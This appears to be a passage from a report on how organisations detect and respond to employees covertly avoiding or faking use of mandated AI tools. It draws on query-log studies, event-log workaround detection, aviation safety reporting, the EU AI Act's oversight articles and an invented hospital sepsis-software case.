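Gong and colleagues counted a query as a repeat only if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already sent that month. To judge whether queries concerned work, they used DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a Chinese language model. They gave it the text of each query along with the employee's position, branch and department, and told it to choose one of three categories:

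- **Clearly work-related.** One example in the instructions came from a complaints specialist who asked how to respond to a foreign customer about an oddly coloured ingredient.
- **Generic or weakly work-related.** This covered questions such as why the columns in a spreadsheet no longer line up. Only about 3% of queries fell into this category.
- **Personal or off-task.** One example asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3.

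The researchers gave the model no information about when an employee sent a query or which target applied at the time, so it could not judge queries more harshly because of the quota.

To check the model's judgments, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. Gong and colleagues compared the majority's choices with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

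kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 94% of queries, for example, and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.8. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The model scored 0.815 against the human majority. On a related measure for several raters, the three people scored 0.872 among themselves, and adding the model as a fourth rater lowered this only to 0.843. A separate method compared the wording of each query with descriptions of the company's business and the employee's role, and led to similar conclusions.

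The model is therefore nearly as good as a person at recognising a query that looks like work, but neither can tell from the text whether the employee wanted the answer. Someone who asks the assistant 200 different questions about medical devices and reads none of the replies would pass both tests. But an honest employee might repeat a query in the hope of a better answer, or ask about fish to learn what the assistant can do. The 31% could therefore overestimate or underestimate faked use. It also doesn't show how many of the other 69% affected anyone's work, because Gong and colleagues could not see what employees did with the answers.

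### What a spike at the target measures

Economists call a pile-up of people at a threshold bunching. They measure it by drawing a smooth curve through the rest of the data and comparing the number of people at the threshold with the number the curve predicts. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant with a target of 200 queries each. If the curve predicts that 5 of them will send exactly 200 queries and 120 do, the excess is 115.

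The excess measures how strongly people conform to the target, not how many of them are faking. Suppose that of the 120 people who finished at exactly 200, 40 sent only filler, 50 did some real work with the assistant and then topped up their total, and 30 asked only real questions but stopped when the counter reached 200. Another 60 people sent only filler and finished between 201 and 220. If the employer disciplined everyone at exactly 200, it would catch 40 of the 100 people who faked all their use, along with 80 people who had done some real work with the tool. Once staff heard about this, they would presumably start finishing at other totals, such as 207.

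Bunching is more useful for judging the target itself. A large spike shows that many people are managing their totals, so the totals are no longer a good guide to how much they need the tool. The employer can learn this without identifying anybody.

### What disappeared when the target fell

The medical-device company later reduced the pressure, which let Gong and colleagues see what it had been sustaining. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target from 200 queries to 100 after branches reported that employees found 200 difficult and time-consuming. Headquarters did not look at what employees had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower target in July and eight more did so by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

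Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues could compare the change in each branch that switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not. If queries per employee fell from 100 to 65 in a branch that switched, and from 100 to 95 in one that kept the old target, the lower target would account for 30 of the 35 lost queries, because the other five would probably have been lost anyway.

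The method assumes that the branches would otherwise have followed similar paths. They had done so before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. The estimated effects were:

| Monthly queries per employee | Change under the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
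| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |

Total use fell by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the fall. The estimate for work-related queries is too uncertain to rule out a loss of a dozen a month. But the number of queries that the model rated 10 out of 10 for relevance rose by 11.5 per employee, so the company probably lost few useful queries.

Employees who liked AI had also been padding their totals. Those who had tried the assistant before it was mandatory cut their repeated and off-task queries by about 38 a month, compared with 23 for everyone else. A manager who treated filler queries as a sign of hostility to AI would have accused some of the company's most willing users.

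Monthly sales rose by about 7% under the lower target, though Gong and colleagues had sales figures for only about 500 people in eight branches, and the confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%. Time savings alone are unlikely to explain the gain. If each of the 28 low-quality queries that a salesperson stopped sending had taken two minutes, the saving would be less than an hour a month, well under 1% of working time. Those queries may have reduced sales by more than their total time suggests, because people sent so many of them in the last days of the month, when they might have been closing sales. The true effect may also be closer to 1%.

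An employer can lower a usage requirement as a test. People who used the tool only to satisfy the rule will then use it less, while those who find it helpful have little reason to change. The employer should also check which queries disappear, as well as how many. If people stop asking work-related questions, the higher target may have been helping them form a useful habit. Lowering the target in some departments before others helps distinguish the effect of the change from a seasonal dip.

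The company's test was incomplete because it halved the quota without removing it. Under the new quota of 100, 11% of monthly totals were exactly 100 and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task, so the quota was probably producing some filler. This kind of test also can't show why people didn't want to use the assistant. They might have found it inaccurate, or they might have had fewer than 200 questions.

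### Searching event logs for workarounds

A query log covers only what people type into one tool, but an event log may show how they did the rest of the job. Researchers at Utrecht University have developed a way of searching event logs for workarounds, called SWORD (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection). *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, a 2022 paper by van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, lists 22 patterns that can indicate a workaround. Sixteen come from earlier research on event logs, and six from workarounds that staff had described in Dutch healthcare organisations.

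| What the search examines | Patterns | Usable without specialist knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 8 | 3 | Someone performs the same step several times in a row |
| Data | 3 | 1 | A value that normally stays fixed keeps changing |
| People | 5 | 3 | One person records two checks that two people should make |
| Time | 6 | 6 | Someone enters a measurement hours after taking it |

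An analyst who knows nothing about the work can apply 13 of these patterns. The other nine require someone to specify in advance what would be wrong, such as a patient going home without a second pain score. These nine can help track a known workaround but can't uncover a new type.

For most of the 13 patterns, the software calculates how many standard deviations each case lies from the average. If patients wait an average of 40 minutes for a particular step, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a wait of 160 minutes is (160 − 40) / 20 = 6 standard deviations above average. The software ranks the cases by this score, and an expert decides whether the most extreme ones involve a workaround, a mistake or an unusual patient.

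*Putting the SWORD to the Test* (2025), a later paper by van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, describes a trial in two departments of a Dutch university hospital. The researchers used a week's data covering 341 emergency visits and 31 patients on a ward for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. The records were detailed enough to check for nine of the 13 patterns. One doctor from each department then reviewed the results in a 90-minute interview. The doctors recognised 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward. Earlier studies that relied on interviews and observation had each taken 20 to 30 hours of staff time.

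One of these workarounds made patients appear to stay in the emergency department for days. The software would not let nurses discharge a patient until they had completed certain checks, even irrelevant ones, such as a pain score for a patient with breathing trouble. On busy days the nurses sent patients home anyway, moved their records to a part of the screen meant for patients who were elsewhere in the hospital, labelled them "Administrative" and completed the checks later. In another case, patients who had never been to the emergency department appeared to have visited it without seeing a nurse. Staff had registered them through that department because other departments found it difficult to register new patients at weekends.

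Both cases support the view that workarounds can point to faults in a system. But neither involved AI, and the staff may not have been hiding anything. The Utrecht researchers' definition of workarounds also excludes deception, so SWORD is not designed to find faked use, although some of its patterns might detect it.

Nobody knows how many workarounds the method misses. Van der Waal explains in *WAM!* (2022) that calculating its accuracy would require experts to label every case in a large log, which would take too long. In the hospital trial, the doctors looked only at the cases that the software ranked highest. Both doctors found it harder to judge steps that other staff had carried out, so a nurse might have recognised more workarounds.

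Software that looks for unusual cases can also fail when a workaround is common. If nine out of ten nurses skip a step, it will flag the one who follows the procedure.

The Utrecht researchers have since tried to make the method easier to use and more precise. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers) presents a program that helps people with little technical experience find suspicious cases in a log. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) uses active learning, in which software chooses the cases an expert should label next.

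Event logs can also show how a workaround develops. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, Van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) tracked ten workarounds and found that some remained stable while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Workers seemed to adopt them in response to their own needs rather than by copying a colleague. If that is also true of avoiding AI tools, avoidance by several people would be stronger evidence of a fault than if they were acting on a rumour. But event logs don't record conversations between colleagues, so the study could have missed some copying.

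### What the log gets wrong

Much of the work in a hospital is never logged. Martin, Gielen and Bergs (2024), in *Process Mining Using Electronic Health Records Data*, observed five nurses on a Belgian ward for a total of 35 hours. Only four of the nurses' 38 kinds of activity left an explicit trail in the patient records: measuring vital signs, preparing medicines, giving them, and moving patients to prevent bedsores. The study is small, but it shows how little an analyst might see. If a nurse ignored a required tool and asked a colleague for advice instead, the conversation would probably leave no trace.

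The entries that nurses did make often had the wrong time. Most nurses updated the records after a round of several patients, and those who entered times themselves tended to give the same approximate time for every patient. Some recorded a medicine as given while they were still loading the trolley. Only the nurse responsible for a patient could make entries about that patient, so colleagues passed information to that nurse on slips of paper. In one case, the nurse typed it in 16 minutes later. An analyst who trusted the log could easily miss a workaround, or see one where there was only ordinary record-keeping.

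Staff sometimes correct a log so that it matches the procedure. Doctors in the Utrecht emergency department are supposed to mark a patient's file when they first see the patient. Van der Waal reports that if a doctor forgets, administrative staff add the mark afterwards. The search found these cases because some of the marks appeared days after the patient arrived. If they had appeared within the hour, the software would probably have missed them.

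In other cases people fulfill the purpose of a rule but leave no record of doing so. At one urology clinic, nurses confirm a drug and its dose aloud with a colleague but don't register the check because that takes too long. To someone reading the log, they seem to have skipped the safety check.

Software that searches for workarounds can also flag expert judgment as evasion. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues traced eight known workarounds in the records of a Dutch hospital. The hospital's software scores patients from 0 to 7 for malnutrition and advises nurses to request a dietician if the score is 3 or more. Nurses sometimes requested one for patients with lower scores, and the researchers' search flagged each of these requests as a deviation. But the nurses had good clinical reasons. For example, a patient who has trouble swallowing and needs tube feeding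 may score below 3 and still benefit from a dietician. Because the score left out information the nurses had, the hospital had more reason to improve the score than to make nurses follow it.

Another rule in the same hospital let nurses in emergencies order a single dose of a drug without a doctor. Some used it when there was no emergency but the doctor was unavailable. The log recorded the order but not whether there was an emergency, so Beerepoot and colleagues looked for wards where such orders made up an unusually large share of all drug orders. This is a reasonable way to choose a ward to investigate, but it cannot show whether a particular order was for a real emergency, even on a ward well above the threshold.

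An event log doesn't record motive either. Someone who stops opening a tool because it gave a wrong answer looks the same in the log as someone who fears being replaced or whose colleague has taken over the task. People who silently avoid a tool also leave nothing like the override comments that helped a hospital network find faulty alerts. Closer monitoring won't show why people avoid the tool, and may make them less willing to explain.

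### Decisions that don't change with the output

A more direct sign of non-use is that a person's decisions stay the same when the tool's output changes. Cases that are alike in every other way are hard to find, but software errors sometimes provide them, as at the child-welfare agency, where workers did not simply follow the wrong scores. In Albright's bail study, by contrast, judges' borderline decisions did change with the recommendation.

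An employer can make a similar comparison wherever a tool has a cut-off. Suppose software flags insurance claims that score 70 or more out of 100. Claims that score 69 and 70 should be almost identical apart from the flag. If staff reject 20% of the claims just below the line and 40% of those just above it, the flag is probably influencing them. Equal rejection rates would mean the flag has no visible effect. But with only 50 claims on each side, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so the employer could easily miss a modest effect. A whole department might handle enough borderline claims for a reliable answer, but one person rarely would.

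Even a clear result would not prove that people had ignored the tool, because they may have checked every flag and found that it added nothing. The child-welfare and bail studies also do not test whether the method can detect concealed non-use, since the workers and judges were free to disagree with the tool openly.

### Viewing times that are too short

An employer might look for people who open a tool's output and close it immediately, since nobody can read a two-page analysis in one second. The best evidence comes from the radiologists whose cursor movements showed how often they looked at the AI's picture. But those who seldom looked could have learned what they needed from the alert and the scan, and how often someone opens a picture doesn't show how long they look at it.

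SWORD includes a pattern for steps that take an unusually long or short time, but the hospital trial could not test it because the logs lacked start and end times. Viewing times can also mislead. Some staff stay logged in when they leave their desks, to avoid logging in again, and the log then shows hours of continuous use. An expert who needs only a glance at a familiar chart may look less diligent than a colleague who is away from their desk.

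### Parallel records

People who don't trust a required system, or can't conveniently use it, often keep their own records. Nurses in the Dutch hospital were supposed to measure patients' vital signs and enter them before the doctor's visit at nine. Many wrote them on paper and typed them in later. One set was dated 8:00 but entered at 11:04. Beerepoot and colleagues could detect this because the nurse entered the time of measurement and the computer added the time of entry. The nurses blamed the rush before the visit and a shortage of portable computers, so the hospital could have fixed much of the problem by buying more computers.

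A paper list or private spreadsheet is good evidence that the official system fails to meet some need, but weaker evidence that people aren't using the system. The nurses did eventually enter their measurements. A second record may also be a sensible precaution when the official one is unreliable, as the F-35's electronic parts records were. The evidence comes from hospital paperwork, not AI tools. This sign would be especially ambiguous with AI tools, because people who ignore the AI and people who carefully check its answers will both have folders of handwritten calculations.

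### Work that continues during an outage

If staff depend on a tool, their work should slow down or get worse when it fails. Suppose a team checks 100 invoices in a morning, and its manager believes it could check only 70 without AI. Usage records show the team running 90% of its invoices through the tool. One morning the tool is down, and the team checks 98. Either the team seldom relied on the tool, or the tool saved much less time than the manager thought. The outage can't show which, because a team that diligently used an unhelpful tool would also have worked at its usual pace without it.

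Evidence for this sign is lacking. Neither the quota study nor the SWORD trial examined an outage, and an outage could mislead in several ways. Staff may keep up without the tool by working through their breaks, postponing difficult cases or following a good backup procedure. A tool that prevents rare errors could also be down for a morning without anyone noticing, even if everyone normally relied on it. The employer would therefore need to compare mistakes and unfinished work as well as speed, over several outages, and include a team that never uses the tool. An office could schedule short interruptions. A hospital should not switch off a drug-safety check to find out who was using it, but it could learn something from the failures that happen anyway.

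## Whether punishment or protection brings out the information

Usage records can show that a tool has stopped affecting people's work, but usually only the people who avoid it can explain why. Managers disagree about how to get them to talk. Some rely on sanctions, which may restore use but may also lead people to hide what they do. Others would protect anyone who comes forward, although that could excuse people who were merely careless.

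Suppose an employer fines people $500 for not using a required tool, and catches one in ten of those who keep quiet about it. Admitting non-use costs $500, while silence costs $50 on average, so staying silent saves $450. If the employer doubles the fine, staying silent saves $900. The larger fine may still persuade some people to use the tool, because the average cost of secretly avoiding it rises to $100. But anyone who still avoids it has more reason to hide it.

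The employer could instead fine only people who hide their non-use. Admitting it would then cost nothing and silence would still cost $50, so the fine would encourage people to report. But someone could skip the tool whenever they liked and report it each time, so the employer has to limit which acts it will forgive.

### Just culture and the substitution test

A just culture sets such a limit by protecting people who report errors and reasonable deviations, and reserving discipline for reckless or malicious acts. A version by the engineer David Marx, which many hospitals use, treats people according to how they understood the risk. A nurse who accidentally overlooks a dosing tool's warning has made an error and needs support. One who stops reading the warnings because they never seem to matter is taking a risk without recognising it, and needs coaching. One who knows that the tool catches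 dangerous mistakes but skips it to leave early is reckless and may deserve discipline.

The substitution test helps to tell these cases apart. James Reason, who proposed the Swiss cheese model, adopted the test from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. It involves judging whether a competent peer with the same training, circumstances and information would have done the same. If so, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent a repeat, because the next person in that position would probably do it too.

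An employer can run the test with real people, for example by showing five nurses from another ward the patient's chart and the tool's advice, without revealing the outcome, and asking what they would do. Five answers are weak evidence, but they are better than a guess by a manager who already knows the patient was harmed.

The test can fail when a whole group has slipped into a dangerous habit. If every nurse on a ward scans barcodes away from the patient, any one of them did what her colleagues would have done. That is a good reason not to single her out, but it doesn't make the habit safe.

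Covert non-use also involves two decisions, to avoid the tool and to hide having done so, and the employer should test them separately. A competent peer might have ignored the same wrong dose but told the pharmacist. If the last person to report a fault was reprimanded, though, a competent peer might well have kept quiet, and the employer should deal with whoever gave the reprimand.

### How American pilots report their mistakes

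The best-known scheme for protecting people who report is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator, the FAA, introduced it after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake, but their warning never reached the pilots who died.

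The FAA decided that it would learn more if it did not receive safety reports itself. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt, then removes any other details that could identify someone and passes urgent warnings to the FAA. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anything that would identify a reporter, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

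Confidentiality has limits. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the NTSB, without removing names.

The scheme also offers reporters a waiver of penalties, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

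- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The five-year condition makes it hard for people to be careless and rely on reports to protect them. Someone who escapes a penalty but has a finding of violation on record cannot count on escaping another for five years.

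The FAA and the aviation community argued for years about how much immunity the scheme should give. In the late 1970s, FAA officials thought the scheme's "blanket immunity", as FAA head Langhorne Bond called it, was stopping them from enforcing the rules properly. Bond proposed a change, but it met immediate opposition and he modified it.

An employer that copied the FAA's conditions word for word would give people who quietly avoid an AI tool confidentiality but no waiver of penalties, because their non-use is usually deliberate and may have gone on for months. The employer would also need to protect reasonable deliberate departures from the rules, as a just culture does, and set a deadline for reporting old ones. In a small workplace, removing names isn't enough to protect people who report. If only one pharmacist works nights, readers will know who wrote a report about the night pharmacy.

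Airlines and other aviation organisations also run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA. More than 500 take part, according to Air Facts Journal, an online magazine for pilots, but these programmes protect pilots only in some circumstances. The magazine prefers the NASA system because pilots can be sure it covers them.

### What the number of reports proves

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so many people are willing to report on these terms. But that number doesn't show how many mistakes people make or how many they don't report. AOPA says pilots often file a report to get the waiver. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake therefore has a stronger reason to report than one whose mistake nobody saw. An employer investigating covert non-use most needs to hear from the people whose non-use nobody has noticed.

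Reports can rise while safety improves. Suppose a hospital has 100 medication errors in a year and staff report 10 of them. The next year it has 60 errors and staff report 30. Reports have tripled while errors have fallen by 40%. In a 1996 study of drug errors, Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with a more open atmosphere recorded more errors, probably because their nurses hid fewer.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for the mistakes they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new rules, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. Protection probably explains much of the increase, but the law also made reporting compulsory, and the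 figures can't separate the two effects. They also don't show how much safer flying became, or whether office workers would respond in the same way.

### Whether monitoring makes people less candid

An employer could watch people more closely instead of encouraging reports. This may reveal more non-use at first, but it also gives people a reason to fake compliance.

For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied how observation affected workers in a Chinese mobile phone factory. Researchers who took jobs on the production lines found that workers had developed faster ways to do their tasks and taught these to newcomers, but switched to the official method when managers were watching. When Bernstein had curtains put around some of the lines, output on those lines rose by 10–15%. By watching closely, managers had slowed the work and learned less about how it was done.

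The study is unusually relevant to workarounds because the workers were hiding useful methods from their managers. But it concerned factory work and measured output, so it doesn't show that the workers became more willing to explain their methods to a manager.

In more recent experiments, Chase Thiel and colleagues found that people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task. They seemed to feel less responsible for their behaviour, although fair treatment weakened the effect. Cheating is an imperfect measure of candour, however, since someone could follow every rule and still say nothing about a faulty tool.

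The evidence from AI at work is more anecdotal. Workers at the games studio kept avoiding the AI agent despite the tracking. The tracking led them to discuss it by telephone, where their employer couldn't hear what was wrong with the agent.

An employer can reduce this problem by keeping the records it uses to improve a tool separate from those it uses to judge people. For example, it could show engineers how often people ignore each type of recommendation, but give managers no figures for individuals. This is a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tests it.

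### Research and advice on AI mandates in 2026

Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company, according to Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* Employees who had to use AI felt their work had lost its meaning, which made them less eager to learn new skills.

The researchers then spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions had similar work, size, pay and promotion rules, and access to the same AI tool for drafting contracts. One manager presented the tool to her paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked his paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time to do. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

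These findings don't show that the manager's wording made the difference. The second division also had formal training, weekly lunches to share what people had learned, sessions with the supplier and time set aside to explore. With only two divisions, even the managers' personalities could explain part of the gap. The study measured use and experimentation, not willingness to report a fault. Paralegals who meet every week to discuss a tool probably have more chances to mention its mistakes, but that is an inference.

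In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, an interview about early observations, Karunakaran also says that when responsibility for an AI-assisted decision is unclear, some people put it off because they fear blame, while others blame the technology or its supplier if things go wrong. Blaming the technology is a risk for any scheme that protects people from punishment. An employer can forgive a nurse for reporting a fault late without accepting that the software was to blame for everything the nurse did.

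Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School call compliance without real adoption "symbolic adoption". The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarises their argument that a technology can help an organisation while threatening the manager who has to approve it. The technology may take over the judgement that made the manager valuable, move decisions elsewhere, or reduce their influence over people and budgets. A manager in this position may praise the technology while quietly making sure nothing changes.

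*Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026) reports an older example from Narayandas. When companies introduced the first sales management software, salespeople refused to enter their data because it might expose how they really won deals. Narayandas also thinks mandates backfire when chief executives announce AI plans and job cuts together, because people then freeze and hope someone else will be laid off.

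This account of why people pretend is plausible, but it is a conceptual argument supported by anecdotes. If it is right, reports about a tool should not go only to the manager who approved it, since that manager may have their own reasons to hide how little people use it.

A promise not to discipline anyone may also fail to address what people fear most. In the Visier survey described by McEachran, 24% of workers named possible job losses among their top concerns about AI. A worker who admits to doing all the work by hand could escape punishment but still lose the job a year later if the employer decides that the next tool can do it.

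Other advice has less research behind it. In *AI Adoption Is a Challenge. Here’s a Solution*, Hermann and Puntoni recommend letting employees help choose what to use AI for, as Colgate-Palmolive and Johnson & Johnson do. They believe this reduces resistance. Involving staff would also let them name unsuitable tasks before a mandate covers them.

Critics of mandates rely on anecdotes too. Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026) cites the payments company Block, where staff reportedly had to use AI for coding or risk losing their jobs, and morale was collapsing. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026) links pressure to use AI with "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but has little substance. In a survey of 1,150 US employees, 41% recalled receiving some. Neither account shows what would have happened at the same companies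 without a mandate.

### The legal power to set a system aside

The European Union's AI Act will soon give some people explicit legal backing for rejecting an AI system's advice. Its special rules for high-risk systems cover many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026, providers must design these systems so that human overseers can control them. An overseer must be free, in any given case, not to use the system, or to ignore, overrule or undo its output.

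This power belongs only to the people whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system, who may not include everyone required to use it. It applies only in particular situations, so it probably doesn't entitle an overseer to abandon a system permanently. It also doesn't include a right to hide the decision.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to follow the provider's instructions and give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. Neither article expressly protects an overseer from discipline. But an employer that punished overseers merely for rejecting the system's advice would struggle to argue that it had given them real authority.

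Deployers must also monitor how a system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must notify the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

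Covert non-use alone would seldom justify suspending a system, because people also avoid reliable tools. But investigating the non-use could reveal a danger that would. An employer that frightens its overseers into silence may therefore miss a danger it has a legal duty to act on.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but did not change Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses such as employment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The later date covers medical devices, as National Law Review notes. The high-risk rules will not help someone who ignores an office chatbot they don't cover.

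### When a ward stops acting on a tool's scores

An invented case shows how a hospital might respond to covert non-use. The hospital requires every ward to use software that scores patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software advises nurses to call a doctor urgently when the score is 70 or more.

On a busy admissions ward, nurses used to call a doctor for 60% of patients who scored just above 70 and 25% of those who scored just below. In the three months since a software update, they have called one for 27% and 26%, with 200 patients in each group. The gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to one, with a margin of error of about nine. Nurses still open every score, so the usage figures look normal.

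The hospital first checks for immediate danger. A senior doctor reviews every patient on the ward that day, because the scores may be wrong, or they may be right and the nurses may be missing sick patients. The doctor also reviews patients on other wards, because if the update introduced a fault, patients may be in more danger where nurses still trust the scores. Putting patients before explanations is an easy judgement, since someone could die during a delay.

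The hospital then provides a safe fallback. The ward returns to its earlier paper chart for spotting sepsis, with a named doctor on call, while the software keeps running in the background for testing. Someone who knows the software well lists everything else it does, such as reminding nurses to repeat blood tests, and the ward arranges to do those tasks by hand. The John S. McCain collision is good evidence for making such a list, because the crew didn't know which safeguard they had given up. The choice of fallback still depends on clinical judgement.

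Next, an interviewer from outside the ward's management talks to the nurses in confidence. The hospital promises in writing not to punish them for avoiding the scores or keeping quiet about it. The promise excludes anyone who falsified a record or knowingly put a patient in serious danger. The interviewer asks what each nurse saw, when it happened, what they do instead and whether they told anyone.

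Twelve of the 20 nurses say they have stopped acting on the scores. Seven had only heard that the scores were unreliable, but five had seen a score that looked wrong, and four of those five mention patients who were receiving oxygen. Two nurses had told the ward manager, who did nothing. Experience in aviation supports keeping such interviews separate from anyone who can punish staff. The exact terms of a promise of protection are a matter of judgement, but the hospital has to keep the promise if it wants staff to believe another one.

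The hospital can now test the software on the ward's own cases. Two doctors from elsewhere read the charts of 400 recent patients, without seeing the scores or what happened later, and judge that 40 needed an urgent visit.

| Who or what identified the patient | Of the 40 who needed an urgent visit | Of the 360 who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software before the update | 34 | 36 |
| Software after the update | 22 | 38 |
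| Nurses since the update | 33 | 45 |

The nurses were right to distrust the new version, which misses 18 of the 40 patients. But the old version would have found five of the seven patients the nurses missed, so a repaired tool would still be worth using. Engineers trace the fault to a field that the ward's monitors leave blank when a patient is receiving oxygen. The new version wrongly treats a blank as meaning that the patient is breathing normally without help.

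Testing the tool on the disputed cases is the best-supported step. The bail and child-welfare studies could show whether people or the software were right only because researchers compared their decisions in the same cases. The doctors' verdicts are imperfect, so the doctors should also report how often they disagreed with each other.

The response depends on what the test finds:

| Finding | Main response |
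|---|---|
| The scores are wrong on this ward | Repair the software or restore the old version, and lift the requirement until it passes the same test |
| The scores are right, but the update made them confusing | Retrain the nurses or improve the display |
| The scores are right, but nurses do just as well without them | Relax or drop the mandate |
| The scores are right and useful, and someone knowingly ignored them | Apply the substitution test, and discipline the person if they were reckless |

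The hospital restores the old version on every ward that has the same monitors and tells the software's supplier about the fault. It doesn't punish the 12 nurses. When it shows the same charts to ten nurses from another hospital, eight say they would also have stopped relying on the scores. Most also say they would have told someone, but the two nurses who did tell someone got no response, so the hospital raises this with the ward manager.

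The hospital also learns from the interviews that one nurse had been inventing patients' temperatures to clear the software's reminders. None of the ten outside nurses would have done this, and the promise does not cover it. The hospital checks whether the ward had enough staff to take the readings, then disciplines the nurse. How to respond to each finding and how severe the penalty should be are mostly matters of judgement.

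Finally, the hospital tells the ward what it found and changed, and again measures the gap at a score of 70. The gap may not return at once, because nurses who have seen the software miss a sick patient may want to see it assess several patients correctly before they act on its scores again. Radiologists in Brisbane still distrusted their AI tool after it had partly improved.
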